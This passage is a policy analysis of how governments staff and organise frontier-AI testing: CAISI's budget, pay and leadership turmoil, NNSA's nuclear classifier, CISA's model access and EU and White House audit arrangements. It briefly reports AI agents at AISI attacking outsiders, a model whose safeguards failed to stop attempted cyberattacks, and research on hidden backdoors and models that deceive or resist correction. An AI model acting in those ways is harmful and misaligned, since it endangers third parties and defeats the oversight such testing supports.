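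The same method gives an annual cost of about $454,000 for each added post, including overheads, contracts and computing. The table applies this figure to the budgets under discussion, two of which come from bills in Congress.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | 33 |
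| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

The result for $15 million fits the comparison with Britain fairly well. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and a centre with under a third as many people would have around 30. The match is only rough because the method assumes the same salary for every post, which IFP acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers.

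Computing would take eight per cent of the larger budget of $71 million. That is less than $6 million, about half the estimated cost of the main Apertus run. Most of the money would pay for people who design tests, run them and read the results. Elicitation alone takes many experiments, and evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem or the question was faulty.

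Some of this work would take less effort over time. IFP expects a good set of tests to last for years before it needs major changes, so engineers could build the tests first and later move to running them. This seems optimistic for cyber tests, since AISI had to rebuild its testing environment when newer models behaved in ways that older ones had not. IFP also treats detecting hidden backdoors as an open research problem that could occupy many more staff.

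### Pay above the federal ceiling

Most federal office staff are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. The top rate for the highest grade, GS-15, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. At the exchange rate used above, that is almost the same as AISI's maximum technical offer of £145,000.

A salary of that size can attract many people with transferable technical expertise, since it is nearly 50 per cent above the median of $131,450 for American software professionals. It is much less attractive to an experienced AI researcher, because Anthropic's wage bill averages about six times that salary per employee.

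The ceiling is a particular problem for senior staff, whose judgement matters most in a small team, because IFP uses it as the midpoint for technical salaries. If an ordinary engineer already earns the maximum, the centre cannot offer higher pay to the team's leader or to an engineer it wants to keep for another five years.

NIST has legal ways around the pay ceiling. It can use two separate pay categories, one for senior scientific and professional posts and one for other senior specialists. It can also appoint people to the "excepted service", which follows different rules from ordinary competitive hiring. IFP recommends these routes for senior researchers and team leaders. They would narrow the pay gap but not close it. Federal pay stays within six figures even with exceptions, so CAISI, like AISI, would still have to attract people with something other than money.

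### Two leaders in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Burns held the post for four days before the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

According to Mitchell, a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

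The reported reason for Burns's removal is more convincing than the official one, which does not explain the decision. His past employment was already known when the department selected him, so either the White House had not agreed to the choice or it changed its mind. His removal also gives other candidates a reason to hesitate. Most people with experience of frontier models gained it at a handful of companies, and a researcher could now lose a government job because of a dispute between the administration and a former employer.

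Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official says the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Yet the department's April announcement called Fall the "next Director" and, at least as Mitchell quotes it, did not mention a time limit. An August letter from Congress suggests that the White House forced him out too, but Axios reported only a resignation, and the evidence for a dismissal is much weaker than in Burns's case.

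Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier and has kept both jobs. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November. The Associated Press reports that other staff have left.

### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed sources. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The halt was meant to be temporary, while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. It came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

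The order, signed on 2 June, gave part of the testing work to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

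Secrecy makes sense for some results, such as a detailed report on how a model broke into a network, which could help an attacker copy the method. It makes less sense for general findings about a commercial model, because developers publish many of these themselves when they release the model.

Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

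Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was more critical. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked the Commerce Department why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the president's Action Plan, the centre was to study these and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". It is hard to see how a report that a model repeats Communist Party talking points would help attackers.

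The centre still publishes some research, so the Associated Press goes too far in saying that it has stopped. NIST's list of AI news includes a joint assessment with AISI from July, after the halt began, which found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI has also continued to publish guidance, including the November draft on uplift.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies and testers whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to. These include watching for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. AISI had to improve its own monitoring and containment after its agents attacked outsiders in July. The guidance draws heavily on existing cybersecurity standards, which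 also suggests that general security engineers can do much of this work.

CAISI has almost stopped publishing its own evaluations of named models, especially American ones. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the centre's work. It may also make hiring harder, because researchers often build their reputations by publishing and CAISI cannot offer them company salaries instead.

### Reporting to the White House

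CAISI reports directly to the director of NIST, according to its careers page, but in practice the White House has become closely involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in about April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the centre. It also reports that in October the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

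A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Critics fear that politics will influence technical findings, or that officials will soften results to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could act in the public's interest. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

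Both sides have a point. AISI also gained a great deal from its early links to the prime minister. However, AISI has continued to publish unwelcome results about leading companies, whereas the White House took over more of CAISI's management while the centre was publishing less. An informal reporting line also leaves no clear record of who is responsible if somebody changes or suppresses a finding. Formal rules on publication would reduce that risk without cutting the centre off from decision-makers.

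### Expertise without much influence

Transformer argues that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but little effect on what the government does. The praise for its staff rests largely on reputation. Its best-known member is Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The number and variety of its evaluations and developers' willingness to provide unreleased models also suggest a capable team.

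However, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff, so it would likely find fewer, and it may have reported some confidentially. Even so, finding none that the companies chose to mention is a weak result for a team with this reputation. Its members may be excellent but too few to do this work regularly.

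There is stronger evidence that CAISI has little influence over major decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a small part when the government put export controls on Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a contest among senior officials, business leaders and others close to the president.

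A lack of legal power does not fully explain this, because AISI cannot compel companies either. AISI has more staff and better political connections, including a chief technology officer who advises the prime minister. CAISI had no comparable position in the White House before October, and its changes of leadership must have made it harder to build trust there.

CAISI has more influence over routine matters. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of models during procurement. Companies and other agencies can use its guidelines, one of which also carries the names of the NSA and CISA. Reuters reports that CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Transformer's judgement is therefore fair about the biggest decisions of 2026 but too harsh about the centre's everyday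 technical work. The move to the White House may increase the influence of three of its experts but reduce the centre's own.

### Money and a legal basis

The president's budget request for 2027 would give CAISI $27 million: an $11 million base, plus $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. That is close to IFP's limited version. The administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not reflect the concern about cyberattacks that followed.

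OpenAI has called for the government to strengthen CAISI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), an article in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity.

Congress has moved more slowly. In late June, the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending, which is $7 million below the president's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

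The legal basis could matter more than the extra money. CAISI's current duties come from Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, which a later administration could drop. A law would make the centre harder to abolish and its jobs more secure, which might help with recruitment. It would not stop the White House from choosing the director or limiting publication unless Congress added rules on those points.

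Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit AI companies. They had not introduced it by July. Its limits on state AI laws had lost it most Democrats' support and almost ended its chances in the current Congress, so its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, so even if they succeeded, CAISI would still need an appropriation before it could hire anyone.

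The smaller bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing whether products are dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and its own national security experts. Moving there could make it easier for CAISI to work with niche specialists, but it would not raise the pay of the general engineers who make up much of the team.

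## Nuclear and cyber specialists in the US government's response to advanced models

Other federal agencies have much of the knowledge CAISI needs for its tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NSA collects signals intelligence and protects classified networks, while CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, helps other departments and critical infrastructure operators defend themselves. NNSA and Anthropic had more than a year to learn together how to test models for nuclear risks. When a model with unusual hacking ability arrived in April 2026, the cyber agencies had no such preparation, and CISA did not have the model.

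### What a weapons specialist adds

An AI researcher usually cannot tell whether a model's answer to a question about nuclear weapons is right. The researcher may miss an error that makes a highly technical answer useless, or not notice that a dull answer supplies the one detail somebody lacked. Much of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is classified, so a company cannot look up the correct ones and write its own test. Even feedback from the government can be sensitive, because an official who tells a company that its model got a secret detail right has confirmed the secret.

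Specialists also know how to make a test realistic, and can focus it on the steps that would hold a weapons programme back rather than on textbook physics. They can recognise harmless questions too. Reactor engineers, hospital physicists and students all ask about the same physics, and a good safeguard does not block them.

According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), an October 2024 presidential memorandum directed the department to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It also directed the department to coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats. The memorandum called for automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers, so NNSA needed software engineers as well as physicists.

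### Red-teaming in a top-secret setting

NNSA had already been testing Anthropic's models for six months. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. A secure environment matters for this kind of test because a specialist's questions can reveal as much sensitive information as the model's answers.

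NNSA supplied people who knew what to ask Anthropic's model and could judge its replies. Anthropic's published account of the project leaves out what the red-teamers found, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models would have helped a weapons programme. The account gives much more detail about what the two organisations did next.

### Turning specialist knowledge into a filter

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and Anthropic began developing a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It looks for conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon.

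NNSA first listed indicators that distinguish such conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate many more, some worrying and some harmless. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose specialists checked the labels. Anthropic then made corrections, and the two repeated the process. Artificial prompts let Anthropic keep its users' conversations private and NNSA keep its secrets. Anthropic says that bridging this gap between a security agency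 and a private company was harder than the technical work.

The technical work was fairly ordinary. Many machine-learning engineers can build a text classifier, and the work didn't require experience with large training runs. But without NNSA's list, the engineers would have had to guess what to look for.

### What the error rates mean

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

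The classifier's only mistakes were missed harmful conversations, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test and 5.2 per cent of its harmful part. The harmful part must therefore have been about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If the test used about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.97^80). In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a small error rate matters. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 harmful ones, a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would give reviewers 3,000 false alarms along with nine or ten real cases.

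The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no error rate for that traffic.

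Its main example of success is that the classifier caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is useful but modest evidence, since those prompts were deliberately worrying and a careful attacker would try to look innocent. The published test is also limited, because NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and checked the labels. It mainly shows that Anthropic's software reproduces NNSA's judgement in clear cases, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear-weapons agencies could have checked that judgement independently.

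Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar filters with NNSA. But the work depends on political goodwill. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of Claude. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government, but its own staff cannot update the indicators with classified knowledge, and no other organization can take NNSA's place.

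### Who had Mythos Preview in April 2026

Cyber expertise is more widely spread than nuclear expertise, and much of it is in private companies. The difficulty in spring 2026 was that the people with the expertise, the people with access to the model and the people making decisions were often in different organisations.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. He and Vice-President JD Vance had already questioned technology executives about the security of AI models. Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also took part in White House meetings with Anthropic. Meanwhile, the White House hastily set up a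 task force of several agencies, according to IFP.

The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector, so it had good reason to call the banks. But it had not been a leading agency on AI before Mythos Preview, and Horizon found little public information about which of its offices would do the work or how many people they had.

NSA had the specialists, and Axios reported on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources, that it was also using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Defense Department, to which NSA belongs, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If the report is right, NSA's need for the model outweighed the department's dispute with Anthropic.

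CISA was in a much worse position. Two days later Axios reported, again from two sources, that CISA did not have the model, even though some other agencies were using it. CISA helps protect banks and power stations, whose operators were worried about this kind of AI. It could still give them general advice, but its staff could not check which flaws the model would find in the software these operators use. AISI, a foreign institute, had published its first test results a week earlier.

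In June, CISA still lacked access but was about to get it, according to reporting cited by Defense One (2026). By then, federal technology leaders were complaining privately that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, had not properly briefed them on how to use Mythos Preview to scan for vulnerabilities. An agency that receives a powerful model still needs people with the elicitation skills that AISI had spent more than two years building, and others who can tell real flaws from false ones.

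### CISA's missing staff

CISA had fewer people for this work than a year earlier. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since Trump returned to office. Some lost their jobs and others resigned. Those who left include David Stern, the main person behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware.

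In August 2026 several Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditors, to examine the effects of CISA's staff losses. They wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it lost. Replacing knowledge is harder to measure than filling vacancies, because a new recruit may be an excellent security engineer without knowing whom to call at a water company or which systems the company cannot switch off.

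Official hiring targets have grown. Early in the year Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, planned to recruit 300 people. In late June Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, promised to fill about 600 posts and said that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". CISA had roughly 2,000 people left after losing nearly 1,000, so if Mullin meant that literally, it would need about 4,000, and 600 recruits would bring it to only 2,600.

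*CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by September CISA had screened and hired about 250 people who could not start until they received security clearances. They would replace about a quarter of those who had left. Andersen prioritized the divisions for operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, along with regional field staff. He did not list AI specialists separately, though he told reporters that AI had changed the threat completely and that infrastructure operators feared being "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities".

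Those priorities are defensible. If AI models find flaws much faster, CISA will need people who can help a hospital or power company fix them, and most of those people need security skills more than AI skills. But CISA also has to judge what new models can do, and Horizon notes that some agencies with important roles have only a handful of full-time AI staff, if any. CISA has an initiative to work with AI companies on cyber defence and a centre that assesses AI risks to infrastructure. In June it was on its third acting director, and the Senate had not recently confirmed a director.

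### Who tests what under the June order

Executive Order 14409, the June order that gave some testing work to agencies other than CAISI, centres on a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A voluntary framework then lets developers share covered models with the government before release.

The table combines Horizon's description of the agencies with their roles under the order.

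| Agency | Main relevant expertise | Role under the order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | One of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent | Helps build the benchmark; its director decides which models count as covered |
| CISA | Defence of civilian agencies and 16 infrastructure sectors | Co-leads the benchmark; issues binding security orders to agencies; helps agencies and operators get defensive tools |
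| Treasury | Security of banks and other financial firms | Co-leads the benchmark and the voluntary framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CAISI, through NIST | Testing frontier models | Consulted on the benchmark and framework |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber policy, with a few dozen staff | Consulted at nearly every stage |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological science; supercomputers; classified facilities | None |

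Through the clearinghouse, the Treasury, AI companies and infrastructure operators are to scan software for flaws, confirm the flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. A model can do much of the scanning, but confirming a flaw takes a vulnerability researcher, and ranking the repairs takes someone who knows which organisations use the software and what would happen if it failed. The Treasury has this knowledge for banks, but has much less reason to have it for hospitals or power stations. CISA is only consulted on the clearinghouse, although it covers all the sectors.

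NSA is well qualified for its part in the benchmark because its people understand real attacks, have clearances, and can use classified information about foreign states' capabilities. According to press reports that Horizon cites, its AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations, so the division is less strict in practice than on paper. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the same centre to work with willing companies on protecting their models from theft and copying, which may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff.

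OpenAI and others argue that a civilian agency should evaluate the models instead. Their case is reasonable because an intelligence agency publishes little and has its own uses for undisclosed software flaws, so a company might hesitate to give it an unreleased model. But CAISI lacked the staff to take over all the evaluations in 2026. A sensible arrangement would have had NSA's specialists design the most sensitive tests and given CAISI a larger part in running and explaining the rest. Under the order, however, NIST is only consulted.

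Under the order, CISA has issued a directive that requires civilian agencies to deal with their highest-risk vulnerabilities within three days. CISA needed specialists to write the directive, but every agency that has to comply needs competent security staff to carry it out.

The order covers only cyber abilities, which makes sense as a response to Mythos Preview but makes no provision for sudden advances in other fields. Horizon notes that a similar jump in biological abilities would involve different agencies, but that there are good reasons to doubt one is coming soon, such as the amount of laboratory work required. The Energy Department has scientists in all the relevant fields, experience evaluating models and facilities for classified tests. NSPM-11 tasks it with commissioning an AI "test range" for national security, but the June order assigns it no tasks.

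### A task force without the cyber agency

On 4 October President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the task force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would be the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

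CISA was again missing from the task force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after the announcement. A month later, CISA still had no visible role. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without CISA.

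Clayton can call on the intelligence agencies, including NSA, for knowledge of foreign attackers and the models. Knowledge of the organisations under attack is harder to replace. CISA's regional staff deal with local operators, many of whom have no security clearance and little reason to know anyone in an intelligence agency. Public announcements have left CISA out, though the task force could consult it privately and may have done so. But CISA had already gone weeks without access to Mythos Preview, so the experts' concern seems justified.

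### Specialists in every agency, or one AI team

A government can combine AI skills with niche knowledge by teaching some of each agency's specialists to work with AI. It can also build one strong AI team and lend it specialists from elsewhere when a test needs them.

Teaching specialists where they already work keeps them close to the classified information and equipment they use and the people they advise. An NNSA physicist can judge a model's answer on a secure network without asking another agency for permission, and a CISA adviser can report test results directly to a power company. Horizon encourages people who know only one of the two fields to apply for government posts and learn the other. Horizon recruits for such posts, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but AISI also hires good engineers who learn about AI risks on the job.

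The disadvantage is duplication, because every agency would need test software, computing and someone who understands elicitation, and they would all compete for the same small group of engineers. Three AI engineers in each of six agencies would cost about $6.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of CAISI's 2026 appropriation, based on the roughly $350,000 per post that IFP assumes for CAISI. With teams that small, an agency may lose its only expert on a particular test if one person leaves.

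IFP favours a central team at CAISI that would develop and run evaluations, working with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security on nuclear, chemical, biological and explosives tests. One group could then reuse the same software and experience for each new model, and developers would have one main place to send their models. IFP also lists ways to borrow capacity, such as temporary loans of staff from other agencies, assignments from outside government and letting agencies pay CAISI for evaluations. It considers these measures piecemeal and unable to sustain even its smaller version of the centre.

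Borrowing cyber specialists from other agencies works badly in an emergency, when the best ones are busiest with their own agency's networks. A specialist on loan also cannot bring classified material to a team that lacks a secure place to use it. If one team does all the testing, a change of leadership or a political dispute can disrupt the whole programme, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed.

In the nuclear project, NNSA's experts stayed where they were and put part of their knowledge into a form that Anthropic could use, without having to become AI engineers. This is probably the best approach for other highly classified subjects, but it took about 16 months from the first red-teaming to the announcement of the classifier. The White House had less than two months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the June order. Agencies therefore have to agree on clearances, secure computers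 and how they will share results before they need them.

For most subjects, combining a central team with specialists in the agencies is better than relying on either alone. The central team can maintain the test software and do most of the elicitation, while NNSA, NSA and CISA keep their specialists and add a few engineers who can run the tools and question the results. CISA has the strongest case for such engineers because it advises many organisations that will never have their own AI expert. But in April 2026 these engineers would have been of little use to CISA without access to Mythos Preview.

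## Contracted testers and outside auditors in Europe and the United States

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can pay other organisations to do the work. Supporters of this approach say the government then needs only enough technical staff to specify the work, check it and act on the result. The European Commission has paid outside groups to help it test models. The American government has instead persuaded AI companies to hire their own auditors, and some members of Congress want the government to license these auditors.

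### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for the first year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It spent that year helping companies comply and discussing technical questions with them. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

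Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to require a company to hand over documents and give access to a model. It can also tell the company to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

The regulator still needs someone who knows what information to request. A developer might report that it trained a model with slightly less than 10^25 operations, which would put the model just below the Act's threshold. Apertus needed about 6 million chip-hours for 6 × 10^24 operations, so at the same efficiency a run of 10^25 would take about 10 million. An inspector who knew how many chips the developer had used, and for how long, could tell whether its figure was plausible. This is one of the few government jobs in which experience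 of large training runs would be directly useful.

### Forty people for safety

The office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and wanted another 35 by the end of the year. In spring or summer 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen put the total at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission added more people around the start of enforcement. The latest total, roughly 165, comes from the news site Forkast and is less reliable than Virkkunen's.

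Forty people is a small team for the work. Forkast also reports that the office has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covering safety and security as well as copyright and transparency. If all of them answer the safety questions, the office will have little more than one safety specialist per company. By comparison, AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

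Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be four times the present safety staff, although some of the other 100 employees presumably also do supervisory work, for instance on copyright.

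The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in 2024. Well-known recruits to the safety unit include Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Hiring Grosse-Holz took an experienced tester from another public institute. Senior posts were harder to fill. When Transformer wrote about the office, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed in December 2024.

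Pay is a likely reason. The Commission employs people as permanent officials, temporary agents or contract agents, and EU pay scales fix the salary for each grade. A manager therefore cannot raise an offer much when a company wants the same researcher.

### Sixty advisers and a €9 million tender

The AI Act gives the office two ways to use experts it does not employ. One is a scientific panel, whose 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The panel advises on systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models fall under the stricter rules. It can also send the office a formal alert about a model that seems to endanger people across the EU, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. The Commission may appoint panel members or other independent experts to do this evaluation.

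Panel members must be independent of AI developers. This is a sensible rule for people who may trigger an investigation, but it excludes everyone who works at a frontier company, and so most people with current experience of large training runs. Former employees can join, but their knowledge will gradually go out of date.

The other way is to buy help. In 2025 the office issued a tender worth €9,080,000, divided into six lots. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice says the contractors will help the office monitor compliance and assess risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the subjects of the lots, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged safety groups to bid, gives the values of four of them.

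| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control, such as models that deceive people or resist correction | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Sociotechnical risks; one lot not tied to a single risk | €2.28 million together, by subtraction |

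The whole tender is worth about as much as CAISI's 2026 appropriation, and roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget. It buys mainly niche specialism. Dividing it by type of risk makes sense, because a biologist who can judge a model's advice on growing a virus has no particular advantage in judging whether a model manipulates people.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group, won the CBRN lot. It will provide threat models (descriptions of how someone could use AI to cause harm), benchmarks based on them and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, will develop the biological tests. Other members include SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights (SecureBio, 2026).

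IFP assumes that a CAISI post costs roughly $350,000 a year. At that rate, €1.8 million would pay for about six people for one year. The Commission is spreading this sum over at least five organisations, so it gets part of the time of many specialists. A public office could hardly employ so many different experts for the same money, and would struggle to keep a full-time specialist in each subject busy.

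The European arrangement has a protection against conflicts of interest that the American one lacks. The Commission pays these contractors and decides what they test, so they have no direct financial reason to please the developer whose model they are assessing, unless they also work for that developer.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems, and an independent "external auditor or evaluator"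 assesses whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor can read records to see whether a company ran the checks it promised, which takes care, knowledge of software and some statistics. An evaluator tests the model itself, which takes elicitation skills and specialists in biology or cyber operations. A company could apparently satisfy the accord with an auditor who confirms that every control ran on schedule, even if nobody outside the company tried to defeat those controls.

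The companies agreed dates with the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committee should aim to meet by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before the standards they are supposed to use to judge the controls. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging the controls against rules they had partly written themselves.

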